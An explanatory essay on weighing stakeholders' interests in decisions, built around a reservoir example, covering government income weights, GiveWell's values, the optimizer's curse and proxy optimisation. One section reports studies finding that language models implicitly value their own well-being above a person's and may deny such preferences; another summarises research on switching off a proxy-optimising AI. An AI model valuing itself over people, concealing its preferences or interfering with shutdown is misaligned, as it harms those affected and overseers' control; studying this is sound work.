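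Pivato notes two problems with reports of happiness or satisfaction. People adapt to their circumstances, and they judge their lives partly by comparison with others. Someone who has been poor for years may report a 7 because they have come to feel content, or because they now expect so little that they give a 7 to a life they would once have called a 4. The score is accurate in the first case, at least if satisfaction is what matters, but in the second it hides a loss. Pivato contrasts a happy slave with a spoiled and self-pitying millionaire, and suggests we might judge the slave worse off even if the slave feels happier.

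An analyst who combines the three scales into an index of quality of life still has to decide how much money a given amount of health is worth, and whether the same exchange rate suits people with very different aims.

### When a rough comparison is enough

Some comparisons between people's utilities don't need an exact scale. Sen's example is whether Nero's gain outweighed the losses of all the other Romans when Rome burned. He proposed using a range of plausible conversion rates between people's utilities and accepting a ranking only if it holds at every rate in the range. Pivato defends rough comparisons of this kind and notes that they are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to quarantine a few people to protect millions from a deadly plague.

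For the reservoir, the manager can take the farmers' loss from a release as the unit. The farmers would lose 2 units in a flood, and the chance of overtopping is 0.1, so holding is worse than releasing if 0.1 × (2 + the town's loss) is more than 1. The manager should therefore release if the town's loss from a flood would be more than eight times the farmers' loss from a release. In the original figures, the ratio is ten. If the manager can say only that it lies between five and fifteen, the comparison is too rough to settle whether to release. If the chance of overtopping were 0.3, the ratio would need to be only about 1.3, and the same rough estimate would be enough to justify a release.

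## How much weight should each stakeholder get?

In the reservoir table, the farmers and the town each have a weight of 1. The two actions tie if the town's weight drops to 0.8 or the farmers' weight rises to 1.25. In the second case, releasing the water scores −25 and holding it scores −5 − 20 = −25. Any higher weight on the farmers changes the verdict to holding the water, even if everyone accepts the common scale.

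The usual argument for equal weight is that it shouldn't matter who bears which loss. If the farmers and the town traded places, so that each had the other's losses, the sizes and probabilities of those losses would stay the same. If the swap still made things better or worse overall, being a farmer would have to matter apart from how well farmers' lives go, and anyone who thinks it does should be able to say how. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle this, since it allows any positive weights. The argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants unequal weights, but it doesn't show that nobody can meet it.

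Giving each group a weight of 1 treats every person alike if the table's losses are totals for all the members of each group. If the losses are averages per member, equal weights count each person in a smaller group more heavily, so the manager has to multiply each average by the number of people in that group. With five farmers for every four townspeople, the result would be a tie.

### Money, priority and special duties

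People give three quite different reasons for multiplying one group's figures by more than another's.

One reason to give poorer people's monetary losses more weight is that the same sum affects their well-being more. A farmer with little income may suffer more from losing £1,000 than a rich townsperson would. Multiplying the farmer's loss by a larger number converts pounds into well-being, so someone who gives everyone's well-being equal weight should do it.

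Another view is that worse-off people have a stronger claim to help, so a unit of well-being matters more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly, even after money has been converted into well-being.

The third is that the evaluator has special duties to some of the people affected. Parents owe more to their own children than to strangers, and a manager employed by the town may owe more to the town. These weights depend on who is choosing. A manager employed by the farmers could accept every number in the table and still be right to reach the opposite verdict. This is hard to reconcile with a form of consequentialism that ranks outcomes the same way for everyone.

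Confusing these reasons leads to double counting. Suppose the farmers would lose £10,000 from a release and £20,000 from a flood. The manager doubles these figures because the farmers are poor, which gives the 20 and 40 in the table. A colleague then notices that the farmers are poor and doubles their losses again. Releasing then scores −40 and holding scores 0.1 × (−80 − 200) = −28, so the verdict is to hold. The colleague could defend the second multiplication as giving priority to the worse off, but would need a separate argument for it and for its size.

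Special duties can also be counted twice. If the manager promised the farmers water, breaking the promise may damage their trust, and that damage should be counted as part of the outcome. Giving the farmers more weight because of the same damage would count it again.

### Priority for the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Instead of adding up people's well-being, a prioritarian first applies a function *f* that rises more and more slowly (a concave function), and then adds:

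Σᵢ f(uᵢ)

If *f* is the square root, raising one person from 1 to 4 adds 1 to the total, and so does raising another from 16 to 25, so three units for the worse-off person count as much as nine for the better-off person. Unlike some egalitarians, prioritarians see nothing good in making the better off worse off when nobody else gains, since that only lowers the total.

Choosing *f* is difficult. A straight line gives utilitarianism, and the more sharply *f* curves, the closer the result comes to the rule that only the worst-off person matters. The square root is convenient for examples, but nobody has shown that it gives the worse-off the right amount of priority. Giving them priority also requires comparing people's levels of well-being, in addition to their gains.

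When outcomes are uncertain, a prioritarian has to decide whether to apply *f* before or after averaging over the possibilities. Suppose option S gives two people 4 each, while option G gives one of them 9 and the other 0, decided by a coin toss.

| Rule | S | G | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add expected utilities | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 | G |
| Ex post priority: take square roots of what people end up with | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 + 0 = 3 | S |
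| Ex ante priority: take square roots of what people expect | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2.12 + 2.12 = 4.24 | G |

Both people expect more from G, so ex post priority conflicts with the ex ante Pareto principle. The conflict can arise even with only one person. If the choice is between giving her 4 for certain and giving her an even chance of 9 or 0, ex post priority implies giving her the 4, although she expects 4.5 from the gamble and nobody else has a competing claim.

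Ex ante priority respects both people's prospects, but its verdict changes once the result of the coin toss is known. Under G, one person then has 9 and the other has 0, which scores 3, so an evaluator who looked at the coin before choosing would pick S whether it was heads or tails. One who hasn't looked picks G, despite knowing that they would pick S if they looked. Ex ante priority also ranks tossing a coin for an indivisible good above giving it to one person outright, as Diamond did.

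Ex post priority seems the better choice for someone who wants nobody to end up badly off, because how well off people end up depends on the actual outcome rather than the expected one. But overruling two people who both want the gamble needs a stronger justification than the shape of the function used to weight their well-being.

The manager can apply both versions by treating each group as one person and assuming the town's well-being is 400 if nothing goes wrong. The verdict then depends on how well off the farmers are.

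| Farmers' level without loss | Release | Hold, ex post | Hold, ex ante | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28.94 | 29.19 | 29.29 | Both hold |
| 200 | 33.42 | 33.41 | 33.49 | Ex post releases, ex ante holds |
| 400 | 39.49 | 39.31 | 39.39 | Both release |

Ex ante priority is more favourable to holding because it applies its weighting to the town's expected loss of 20 rather than to the loss of 200 that the town would suffer in a flood.

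### Weights in government guidance

Governments mostly use weights to adjust for income. In HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, the weight for a group is

(national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust household incomes for the number of adults and children. The exponent in the weighting formula, 1.3, estimates the elasticity of the marginal utility of income, which measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. At 1.3, doubling someone's income cuts the value of an extra pound to about 41% of what it was. Because the exponent reflects only this conversion from money to well-being, the formula gives no further priority to the worse off.

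In 2023, the United States introduced a similar formula with an elasticity of 1.4 in Circular A-4, the budget office's guidance on analysing regulations. The table compares the weights, with an elasticity of 1 added for reference.

| Group's income ÷ national median | Elasticity 1.0 | Elasticity 1.3 (UK) | Elasticity 1.4 (US, 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3.00 | 4.17 | 4.66 |
| 2/3 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.76 |
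| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4/3 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 8/3 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 16/3 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

If the reservoir losses were sums of money and the town had the national median income, the British formula would reverse the verdict if the farmers' income were at least 16% below the median. HM Treasury requires weighted estimates to appear next to unweighted ones, so the manager would have to show both results. It also tells analysts to consider testing a range of weights when a group's income is uncertain. The elasticity is uncertain too. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5 but assumes 1.0 when comparing people at different dates.

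The American weights were optional. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025), agencies could use weighted estimates as their main result unless these were less informative about welfare, but they always had to publish unweighted ones. A White House order (2025) directed the head of the budget office to revoke the circular that allowed the weights and reinstate the 2003 version.

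Many specialists opposed the weights from the start. *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025) reports that the nine peer reviewers mostly thought the changes to distributional analysis ill-advised. Viscusi (2024) argued in *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) Social Welfare Function* that the weights were a wasteful way to help poor people. Suppose a household with an income of $25,000 owns a house worth $25,000. Its weight is about 4.66, so the government could justify spending up to $116,400 to protect the house. If the government instead paid the owner $70,700 and left the house unprotected, the owner and the taxpayers would each be $45,700 better off. Viscusi also worries that payouts above a house's market value would encourage people to rebuild where it floods.

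The cash argument works when someone actually pays. A reservoir manager who can release the water and compensate the farmers should probably do that. Without a compensation fund, the manager has to choose between the two actions as they are, and the farmers' poverty still makes their losses worse.

Leaving out the weights isn't neutral either, because adding up pounds favours people with money. At an elasticity of 1.3, someone with twice your income counts about 2.5 times as much as you do. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, cite a similar finding by Backus and colleagues that averaging monetary gains from a policy implicitly favours people with high incomes. They propose looking at the median gain as well as the average, because the median doesn't require comparing how strongly different people feel. But if most people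 in the valley were farmers, the median would ignore how bad a flood was for the town.

Income weights can easily go wrong when applied to risks of death. If an agency already values every life at the same sum, the weights would make the life of someone on a third of the median income count 4.66 times as much as the life of someone on the median. If it instead values each life by what that person would pay for safety, richer people's lives get higher values, and the weights work in the opposite direction. The two effects cancel only if willingness to pay also has an income elasticity of 1.4. The 2023 guidance exempted risks of death from the weights, but Viscusi argues that its reason conflicts with the evidence on how willingness to pay varies with income.

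Income weights also don't determine whose welfare is counted. HM Treasury tells analysts to normally measure social value for the United Kingdom as a whole, which effectively gives most effects on non-residents a weight of zero. A government can defend this as a special duty to its residents, but it is a far larger adjustment than any weight in the table.

### A charity's weights

GiveWell recommends charities by how much good they do per dollar, so it has to compare saving lives with raising incomes. It gives a value of 1 to doubling one person's consumption for a year. On the same scale, saving a newborn is worth 84 and saving a child aged five to nine is worth 134. After that, the value falls gradually with age, from 134 to 12.

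Measuring gains in doublings of consumption already adjusts for poverty, so giving poorer people extra weight for their low income would count their poverty twice. An extra $300 doubles the consumption of someone who lives on $300 a year, which scores 1. For someone who lives on $30,000 a year, the same $300 is a 1% gain, which scores about 0.014.

The values for saving lives are harder to interpret, because they mix how much a person loses by dying with how much that loss matters. Years of life lost can't fully explain these values, since a newborn has more years ahead than a five-year-old but gets a lower value.

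Some of the numbers come from people like those the charities serve. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* describes a survey of 1,820 people with low incomes that the research organisation ran in Ghana and Kenya in 2018 and 2019. GiveWell (2025) reports that respondents valued preventing deaths more highly, relative to higher incomes, than its staff had, and valued children's lives much more than adults'. GiveWell combined the results with its other work and settled on a basic ratio of 100 to 1 between preventing a death and doubling someone's consumption for a year.

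The choice of ratio can change where the money goes. If a donation could either save one five-year-old or double the consumption of 120 people for a year, a value of 134 favours saving the child, while the basic ratio of 100 favours the 120 people.

Asking the people affected seems fairer than asking only staff, but their answers are difficult to turn into numbers. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports that a substantial share of respondents chose to save an extra life rather than give out cash, however many people would receive the cash. Such an answer sets no upper limit on the value of a life, and respondents may not make the same choice in practice. GiveWell commissioned new studies in 2025.

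### Do people prefer a sum or a compromise?

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether people agree with adding up utilities. They compared the sum with the product of people's utilities, called the Nash social welfare function. They treat the product as a contractualist rule, meaning a rule for finding a solution everyone involved could agree to.

In one scenario, a health department considers three proposals that would each reduce the cost of a medical visit for three groups of equal size.

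| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Proposal two has the highest sum and proposal three has the highest product. Across scenarios in which the two rules disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers chose the proposal with the highest product 116 times out of 216 and the one with the highest sum 37 times. When participants also saw bar charts, the gap widened to 165 against 26, even though the charts were designed to make the sum easy to see and the proposal with the highest sum covered the largest area.

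The numbers-only result is weaker than it looks, because many people who saw no chart probably didn't work through the figures. In other scenarios, where both rules favoured the same proposal, participants chose it in only 56 of 132 answers in that condition, compared with 97 of 132 with the area charts.

Participants were asked to choose the "best compromise", a phrase that invites an even split, and might have answered differently if asked which proposal would do the most good. They were all adults in the United States.

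The results are also less of a problem for adding than they seem. Moore and colleagues note that maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. A prioritarian who uses the logarithm as *f* would therefore make the same choices as someone who maximises the product, without appealing to agreement. So would a utilitarian who thinks that each extra dollar, or minute saved, is worth less than the one before. The experiment is good evidence that people dislike adding up raw quantities, but it doesn't show which of these reasons they have.

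How often the choice of rule matters depends on the cases. The sum and the product gave different verdicts in 17% of scenarios with random outcomes between 1 and 101, but in only 0.7% of scenarios in data from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

### Weights implied by language models' choices

A language model can favour some groups over others even if nobody gave it any weights. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), researchers repeatedly asked models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and allowed them to answer only "A" or "B". They then looked for utilities that would best explain the answers. For each country, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* lives:

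U(N) = a ln(N) + b

One life in Japan is worth *N* lives in the United States when the two utilities are equal. Since ln(1) = 0, this happens at

N = exp[(b_Japan − b_US) / a_US]

For GPT-4o, the answer was roughly ten. The same method showed that the model valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives, and Chinese lives above American ones. The results also implied that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model might deny having these preferences.

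The ten-to-one ratio is not quite the same as the stakeholder weight *w* in the expected-utility formula, because *w* multiplies every life by the same number. On a logarithmic curve, going from 10 lives saved to 100 adds only as much utility as going from 1 to 10. The exponential also magnifies small differences between the two values of *b*. If *a* is 1, a gap of 2.3 gives a ratio of about ten, and a gap of 1.6 gives about five.

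Later work found that models rank outcomes consistently across settings, but their exchange rates between outcomes depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) asked five models to make choices about 50 outcomes, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking hardly changed between settings (average correlation 0.96). But for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate across settings was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of 1.89.

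In the reservoir example, changing a weight by a factor of 1.25 is enough to change the verdict. A model that used its own implied weights might therefore release the water when writing a news article and hold it when writing a school essay. Trhlik and colleagues found a disturbing shift of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the school essay setting, it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none when given no task.

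These checks did not include GPT-4o, so they don't directly overturn its ten-to-one figure, but they make it unwise to treat any such figure as a fixed property of a model. Studies using other methods have also found bias against particular groups. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports that several models' moral judgements disadvantage men, though the pattern varies between models. It cites work by Hatemo and colleagues in which nationality influenced models' choices about whom to sacrifice more than gender or age did.

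It is less clear that models act on these preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first confirmed that seven models gave consistent answers, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a pretend competition. The prompt said that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time, about what chance would give. The models were able to do better, since work they wrote after a plain request for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons.

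This is good evidence that the rankings don't motivate models the way a reward motivates a person. It is weaker evidence about decisions where the model chooses who gets help. Zhou and Ackerman mention earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences did predict their advice about donations. Anyone who uses a model to compare actions should therefore state the weights and rerun the case with the groups swapped. If the verdict depends on the groups' names instead of their losses, the model is using weights that nobody chose.

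Training can change the preferences too. In *Utility Engineering*, fine-tuning a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. This replaces stakeholder weights nobody chose with those of a particular group, but doesn't establish that the group chose well.

### Future people and animals

Most disagreements about weights concern factors of two or ten. Deciding whether to include future people or animals at all can matter much more, because there may be so many of them.

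The reservoir's margin is 4 units. If a release would strand 1,000 fish, an average loss of 0.004 units per fish would cancel it. The evaluator needs to ask how much a fish can suffer, which is a matter of the common scale, and separately how much a given amount of suffering counts when a fish is the one suffering, which is a matter of weight. An evaluator who lowers both numbers because fish have simple minds is double counting again.

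For future people, the evaluator has to distinguish discounting money from discounting well-being. If incomes grow by 2% a year, people in 50 years will be about 2.7 times as rich, so an extra pound will do them less good. With an elasticity of 1.3, it will do about 28% as much good as a pound today. The same adjustment applies between rich and poor people now. Discounting well-being itself gives people less weight because of when they live. Even at 1% a year, suffering 500 years from now would count less than 1/140 as much as the same suffering today, which is hard to defend if only the date differs.

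Without that discount, future people can easily outweigh everyone alive. If overtopping would damage the dam so badly that the valley lost 1 unit a year for the next 1,000 years, holding the water would carry an extra expected loss of 100, and its score would fall from −24 to −124. The manager should then hold only if the farmers' weight exceeded 7.5, instead of 1.25.

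## What happens when the model leaves effects out?

The reservoir manager counted only the farmers' and the town's losses. Released water might also drown cattle grazing below the dam or wash out a footbridge. These are unmodelled effects, which matter to the value of an action but are missing from the calculation. Releasing scores only 4 more than holding, so unmodelled harms of release reverse the verdict if their expected total is above 4. A 5% chance of a harm of 100 would be enough, since its expected harm is 5.

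### When an omission is harmless

Let *r* be the expected value of everything the manager left out about releasing, and *h* the same for holding. The true lead of release over holding is

4 + *r* − *h*

Release is still the better action as long as this is positive. An omission that is the same for both actions cancels out, however large it is. If the storm will ruin the valley's roads whatever the manager does, the manager can leave the roads out of the table. The verdict also stays the same if the omitted difference is smaller than the margin, or if it favours the action that already scores higher. But small omissions can add up to more than the margin. Three unmodelled harms of release, at 1.5 each, are individually well below a margin of 4 but total 4.5.

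Other people's reactions are easy to miss because they come later. If the manager releases water before every storm, developers may build on the flood plain, and the next flood will do more damage. Similarly, a donation to a charity may lead other funders to spend their money elsewhere. In GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023), this effect alone lowers the estimate for a bednet campaign in Uganda by 33%.

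Precedent and trust are hard to fit into a table about one storm. People downstream who have moved their cattle for nine needless releases may ignore the tenth siren. Farmers may also stop reporting their needs honestly if the manager had promised them the water. These effects fall on later decisions, so a manager who scores each storm separately never counts them.

Some harms, such as a winter spent in fear of the dam, are left out of the model because nobody knows how to measure them. Leaving a harm out has the same effect as valuing it at zero, which is seldom anyone's best estimate.

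Omitted effects can be good as well as bad. In GiveWell's Uganda estimate, deaths prevented among older people add 15% to the benefit from saving children under five, and higher incomes later in life add another 71%. Still, there is some reason to expect omissions to make a proposed action look better than it is. People usually propose an action for its intended benefit, so that benefit is in the table from the start, but a side effect is included only if somebody thinks of it.

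### Why the winner usually disappoints

Choosing the action with the highest score favors actions whose harms the model leaves out. Suppose ten plans are all truly worth 0, but the model leaves out a harm of 10 from five of them. Those five score 10 and the others score 0, so the chosen plan is certain to have a missing harm, even though only half of the plans do.

The same thing happens when the errors are random. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that an evaluator who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. Suppose ten options are all worth 0, and the evaluator estimates each with an independent error drawn from a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The option with the highest estimate is then the one with the highest error, and on average that estimate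 is about 15.

| Options compared, all truly worth 0 | Average apparent value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15.4 |
| 30 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 25.1 |

If the ten options really are all worth 0, it makes no difference which one the evaluator chooses. The error matters when the evaluator compares the winner with an option outside the group. The evaluator will then choose an option that looks worth 15 but is worth 0 over an eleventh option known to be worth 8.

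The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures for three options, when the true values are one standard deviation of error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. When they are three standard deviations apart, the average disappointment is 0.07 standard deviations and the chance of picking the best option is 98%.

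Ordinary error bars are less reliable for the winner. A 95% confidence interval around any one of the ten estimates extends 19.6 in each direction and misses the true value 5% of the time. An interval around the winner misses about 22% of the time, because it does so whenever any of the ten estimates is above 19.6. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops intervals that account for the selection, which can be used to estimate the effect of the best policy in a randomised trial, for example.

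### The Bayesian correction

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning a probability distribution for the option's true value before anyone has analysed it. If the prior has mean *m* and standard deviation τ, and the estimate's error has standard deviation σ, the corrected value is

*m* + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (estimate − *m*)

With a prior mean of 0 and standard deviations of 5 for the prior and 10 for the error, the fraction is 25/125, so each estimate shrinks to a fifth. An option that looks worth 15 is worth 3 on average, and the eleventh option, worth 8, is the better choice. The correction is exact if the prior is correct. For example, when the true values of ten options do vary with a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate averages 17.2 and the option with that estimate is worth 3.4 on average.

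Shrinking every estimate by the same fraction towards the same mean doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking can change when some estimates are more reliable than others. For example, an option estimated at 8, with an error of only 5, shrinks by half to 4 and so beats the option that shrank from 15 to 3. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* points to a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu on this problem. If reliability varies enough, the option with the highest score is predictably the wrong choice.

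Shrinkage can raise a score as well as lower it. Suppose the manager is sure that releasing water scores −20, but the −24 for holding it comes from a rough model with a standard error of 10. In earlier storms like this one, the expected score for holding averaged −10, with a standard deviation of 10. Shrinkage moves the score for holding to −17, halfway between −24 and −10. That is better than −20, so the manager should hold the water.

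Finding the prior is the hard part. When there are many comparable options, their estimates can help. If the estimates have a variance of 125 and the error variance is known to be 100, the true values have a variance of about 25. According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which is a method of this kind, and so did a paper published a year later. A manager with one dam and two actions can't get a prior this way.

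### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, used the correction to argue about how people should give. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he criticised donors who multiply rough guesses together and give to whichever charity has the highest result. This method gives them no reason to prefer a well-supported estimate to a wild one. Under this method, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit would have to walk past if they guessed that $1,000 of medical research might save two lives.

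One of his examples compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate built this judgement into its rankings by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average, 3.66, to each beer's real ones. That formula gives the first restaurant (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66)/13 = 3.97 and the second 4.70.

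Suppose experience suggests that actions have an average value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone claims that an action is worth *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. The corrected value is *X*/(*X*² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so the bigger the claim, the less it counts. Many people instead discount extravagant claims by assuming that they are 99.99% likely to be false, but the resulting value, 0.0001*X*, still grows without limit as *X* does.

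Karnofsky doubted that anyone could make this correction properly for charities, since nobody knows which group of past actions should supply the prior. He recommended relying partly on intuition and trusting conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support. He also reported that the more GiveWell investigated an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that this was an argument against bad estimates of expected value, not against the goal of maximising it. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky, thought the reply missed the practical point. He agreed that expected value was a fine goal but thought explicit calculations of it were usually misleading. Both are right, and they disagree mostly about how often a calculation is good enough to use.

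A more serious objection is that the prior almost entirely determines the result. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* points out that, under Karnofsky's bell curve, a true value of 10 has a density about e⁻⁵⁰ times that of a true value of 0. The model discounts huge benefits because its prior practically rules them out from the start. If the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve instead, very high values are much less rare and the correction is weaker.

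The post gives the example of an invention called a metawidget. Before any research, it has a 0.4999 chance of being worth 0, a 0.5 chance of being worth 1 and a 0.0001 chance of being worth 100, so its expected value is 0.51. An analyst finds the right answer half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random. If the analyst reports 100, the expected value rises only to 0.54. But if the initial chances had been 0.49 for 0 and 0.01 for 100, the same report would raise the expected value from 1.5 to about 4.4. Deciding whether to fund the invention therefore requires the prior probabilities, which the analyst's report doesn't include.

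An evaluator can also correct an estimate twice. If the person who made the estimate already allowed for how rarely projects succeed, shrinking it again makes it too low. Before applying any discount, the evaluator should ask what discounts the estimate already includes.

Chris Smith, a former GiveWell analyst, objected from the opposite side in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). He thought the Bayesian correction was excellent for organisations with long records of forecasts and results, but unworkable for most charitable giving, which lacks such records. He wrote that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution." His objection is a good reason to distrust the exact size of a correction. But a donor who takes a rough estimate at face value is also using a prior, one that treats all true values as equally likely, and that prior is harder to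 defend than most guesses.

### Optimising an incomplete score

The optimizer's curse comes from random errors, but a score that always leaves out the same thing is also dangerous, because a powerful optimizer will sacrifice whatever is missing. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about when this is certain to end badly.

In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and people want more of every one. Resources are limited, and every attribute uses some of them. A person gives a robot a proxy, a score that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising that score as far as it can. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy, and get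 a higher score.

This need not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable, so the theorem adds two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a bounded set, so that pushing any attribute far enough leads to a state that is either impossible or below that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, the robot eventually pushes true utility below any level you choose, whichever attributes the proxy includes.

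Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a content recommendation system to illustrate the problem. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each.

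| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimising the proxy helps, because revenue and engagement are scarce and easy to increase. After the midpoint, each gain in the proxy is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to achieve it. In the last step, the system loses 2 units of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 units of the proxy. A designer who looked only at the proxy would see steady improvement.

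A reservoir manager who chooses once between two actions can't do much damage of this kind, but a program that sets the gates every hour of the year has vastly more schedules to choose from. If its score leaves out fish, any schedule that takes a little more water from the river for the farmers will score higher, until the river is dry.

The result depends on competition for resources between the counted and omitted attributes. Some omitted goods improve along with the counted ones, as when a safer dam also lets people sleep better. Optimisation does not harm these goods until the resources run out. The theorem concerns the long run, so it does not estimate how soon the losses begin. In the table, they begin when the proxy has reached about 70% of its maximum.

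One proposed remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute at its present level. Any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in true utility. But the designers left those attributes out because they couldn't list or measure them all, and telling a robot not to disturb them is just as hard.

Another remedy is to let a person watch and change the proxy at regular intervals. This still guarantees nothing if the robot is wasteful, because it might destroy a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the score. The only safe course then is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can guarantee some progress by putting into the proxy the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resources, and stopping the robot or changing the proxy while they still do. For the recommendation system, that means stopping at 5 each. The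 robot must also work slowly enough for the person to keep up, and must not interfere with the switch.

Combining the two remedies reaches the best possible state in the model. At each step, the proxy includes only the attributes that yield the most and the least utility per unit of resources, and the robot leaves the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that both parts are hard to build. The person must also be able to tell how much every attribute matters at each step, so the combined method helps with values that people recognise when they see them but not with harms that nobody notices.

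### When the model itself is wrong

A calculation can include every important effect and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, then

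P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The risk of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion. Almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so a more precise calculation would barely change the total.

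A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too low. Journals had retracted only about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database, but according to a statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases. Ord and colleagues suggest a 1 in 1,000 chance of error for each simple calculation, which would give an assessment with 50 such steps about a 5% chance of containing a mistake. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction to their study of disappointed optimisers after a consultant noticed an error in their simulation. They had reported an expected disappointment of 0.22 instead of 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart.

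Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by separating its theory, model and calculations. For a dam, the theory is the physics of water and concrete, and the model describes the particular dam. If the theory is adequate with probability 0.999, the model with probability 0.992 given an adequate theory, and the arithmetic is right with probability 0.999, then the argument is sound with probability 0.99.

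Suppose engineers calculate a one in a million chance that opening the gates will make the dam collapse, a loss of 500,000 units. The expected loss is 0.5, less than the 4 units by which releasing the water beats holding it. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that their analysis is flawed, in which case the chance of collapse is 1 in 1,000. The total probability is then about 11 in a million and the expected loss about 5.5. Releasing now scores −25.5, which is worse than −24 for holding. But if the same flaw would make a collapse equally likely when the manager holds the water, the extra risk cancels out and releasing still scores higher.

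If a report calculates a risk of 30%, a flaw in it could just as easily mean that the real risk is lower as that it is higher. But a risk of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a great deal of room to rise, so allowing for flaws makes the estimate larger. This resembles Karnofsky's correction, which reduces estimates of huge benefits, because in both cases an extreme figure from a fallible source should move towards what one would have expected without it.

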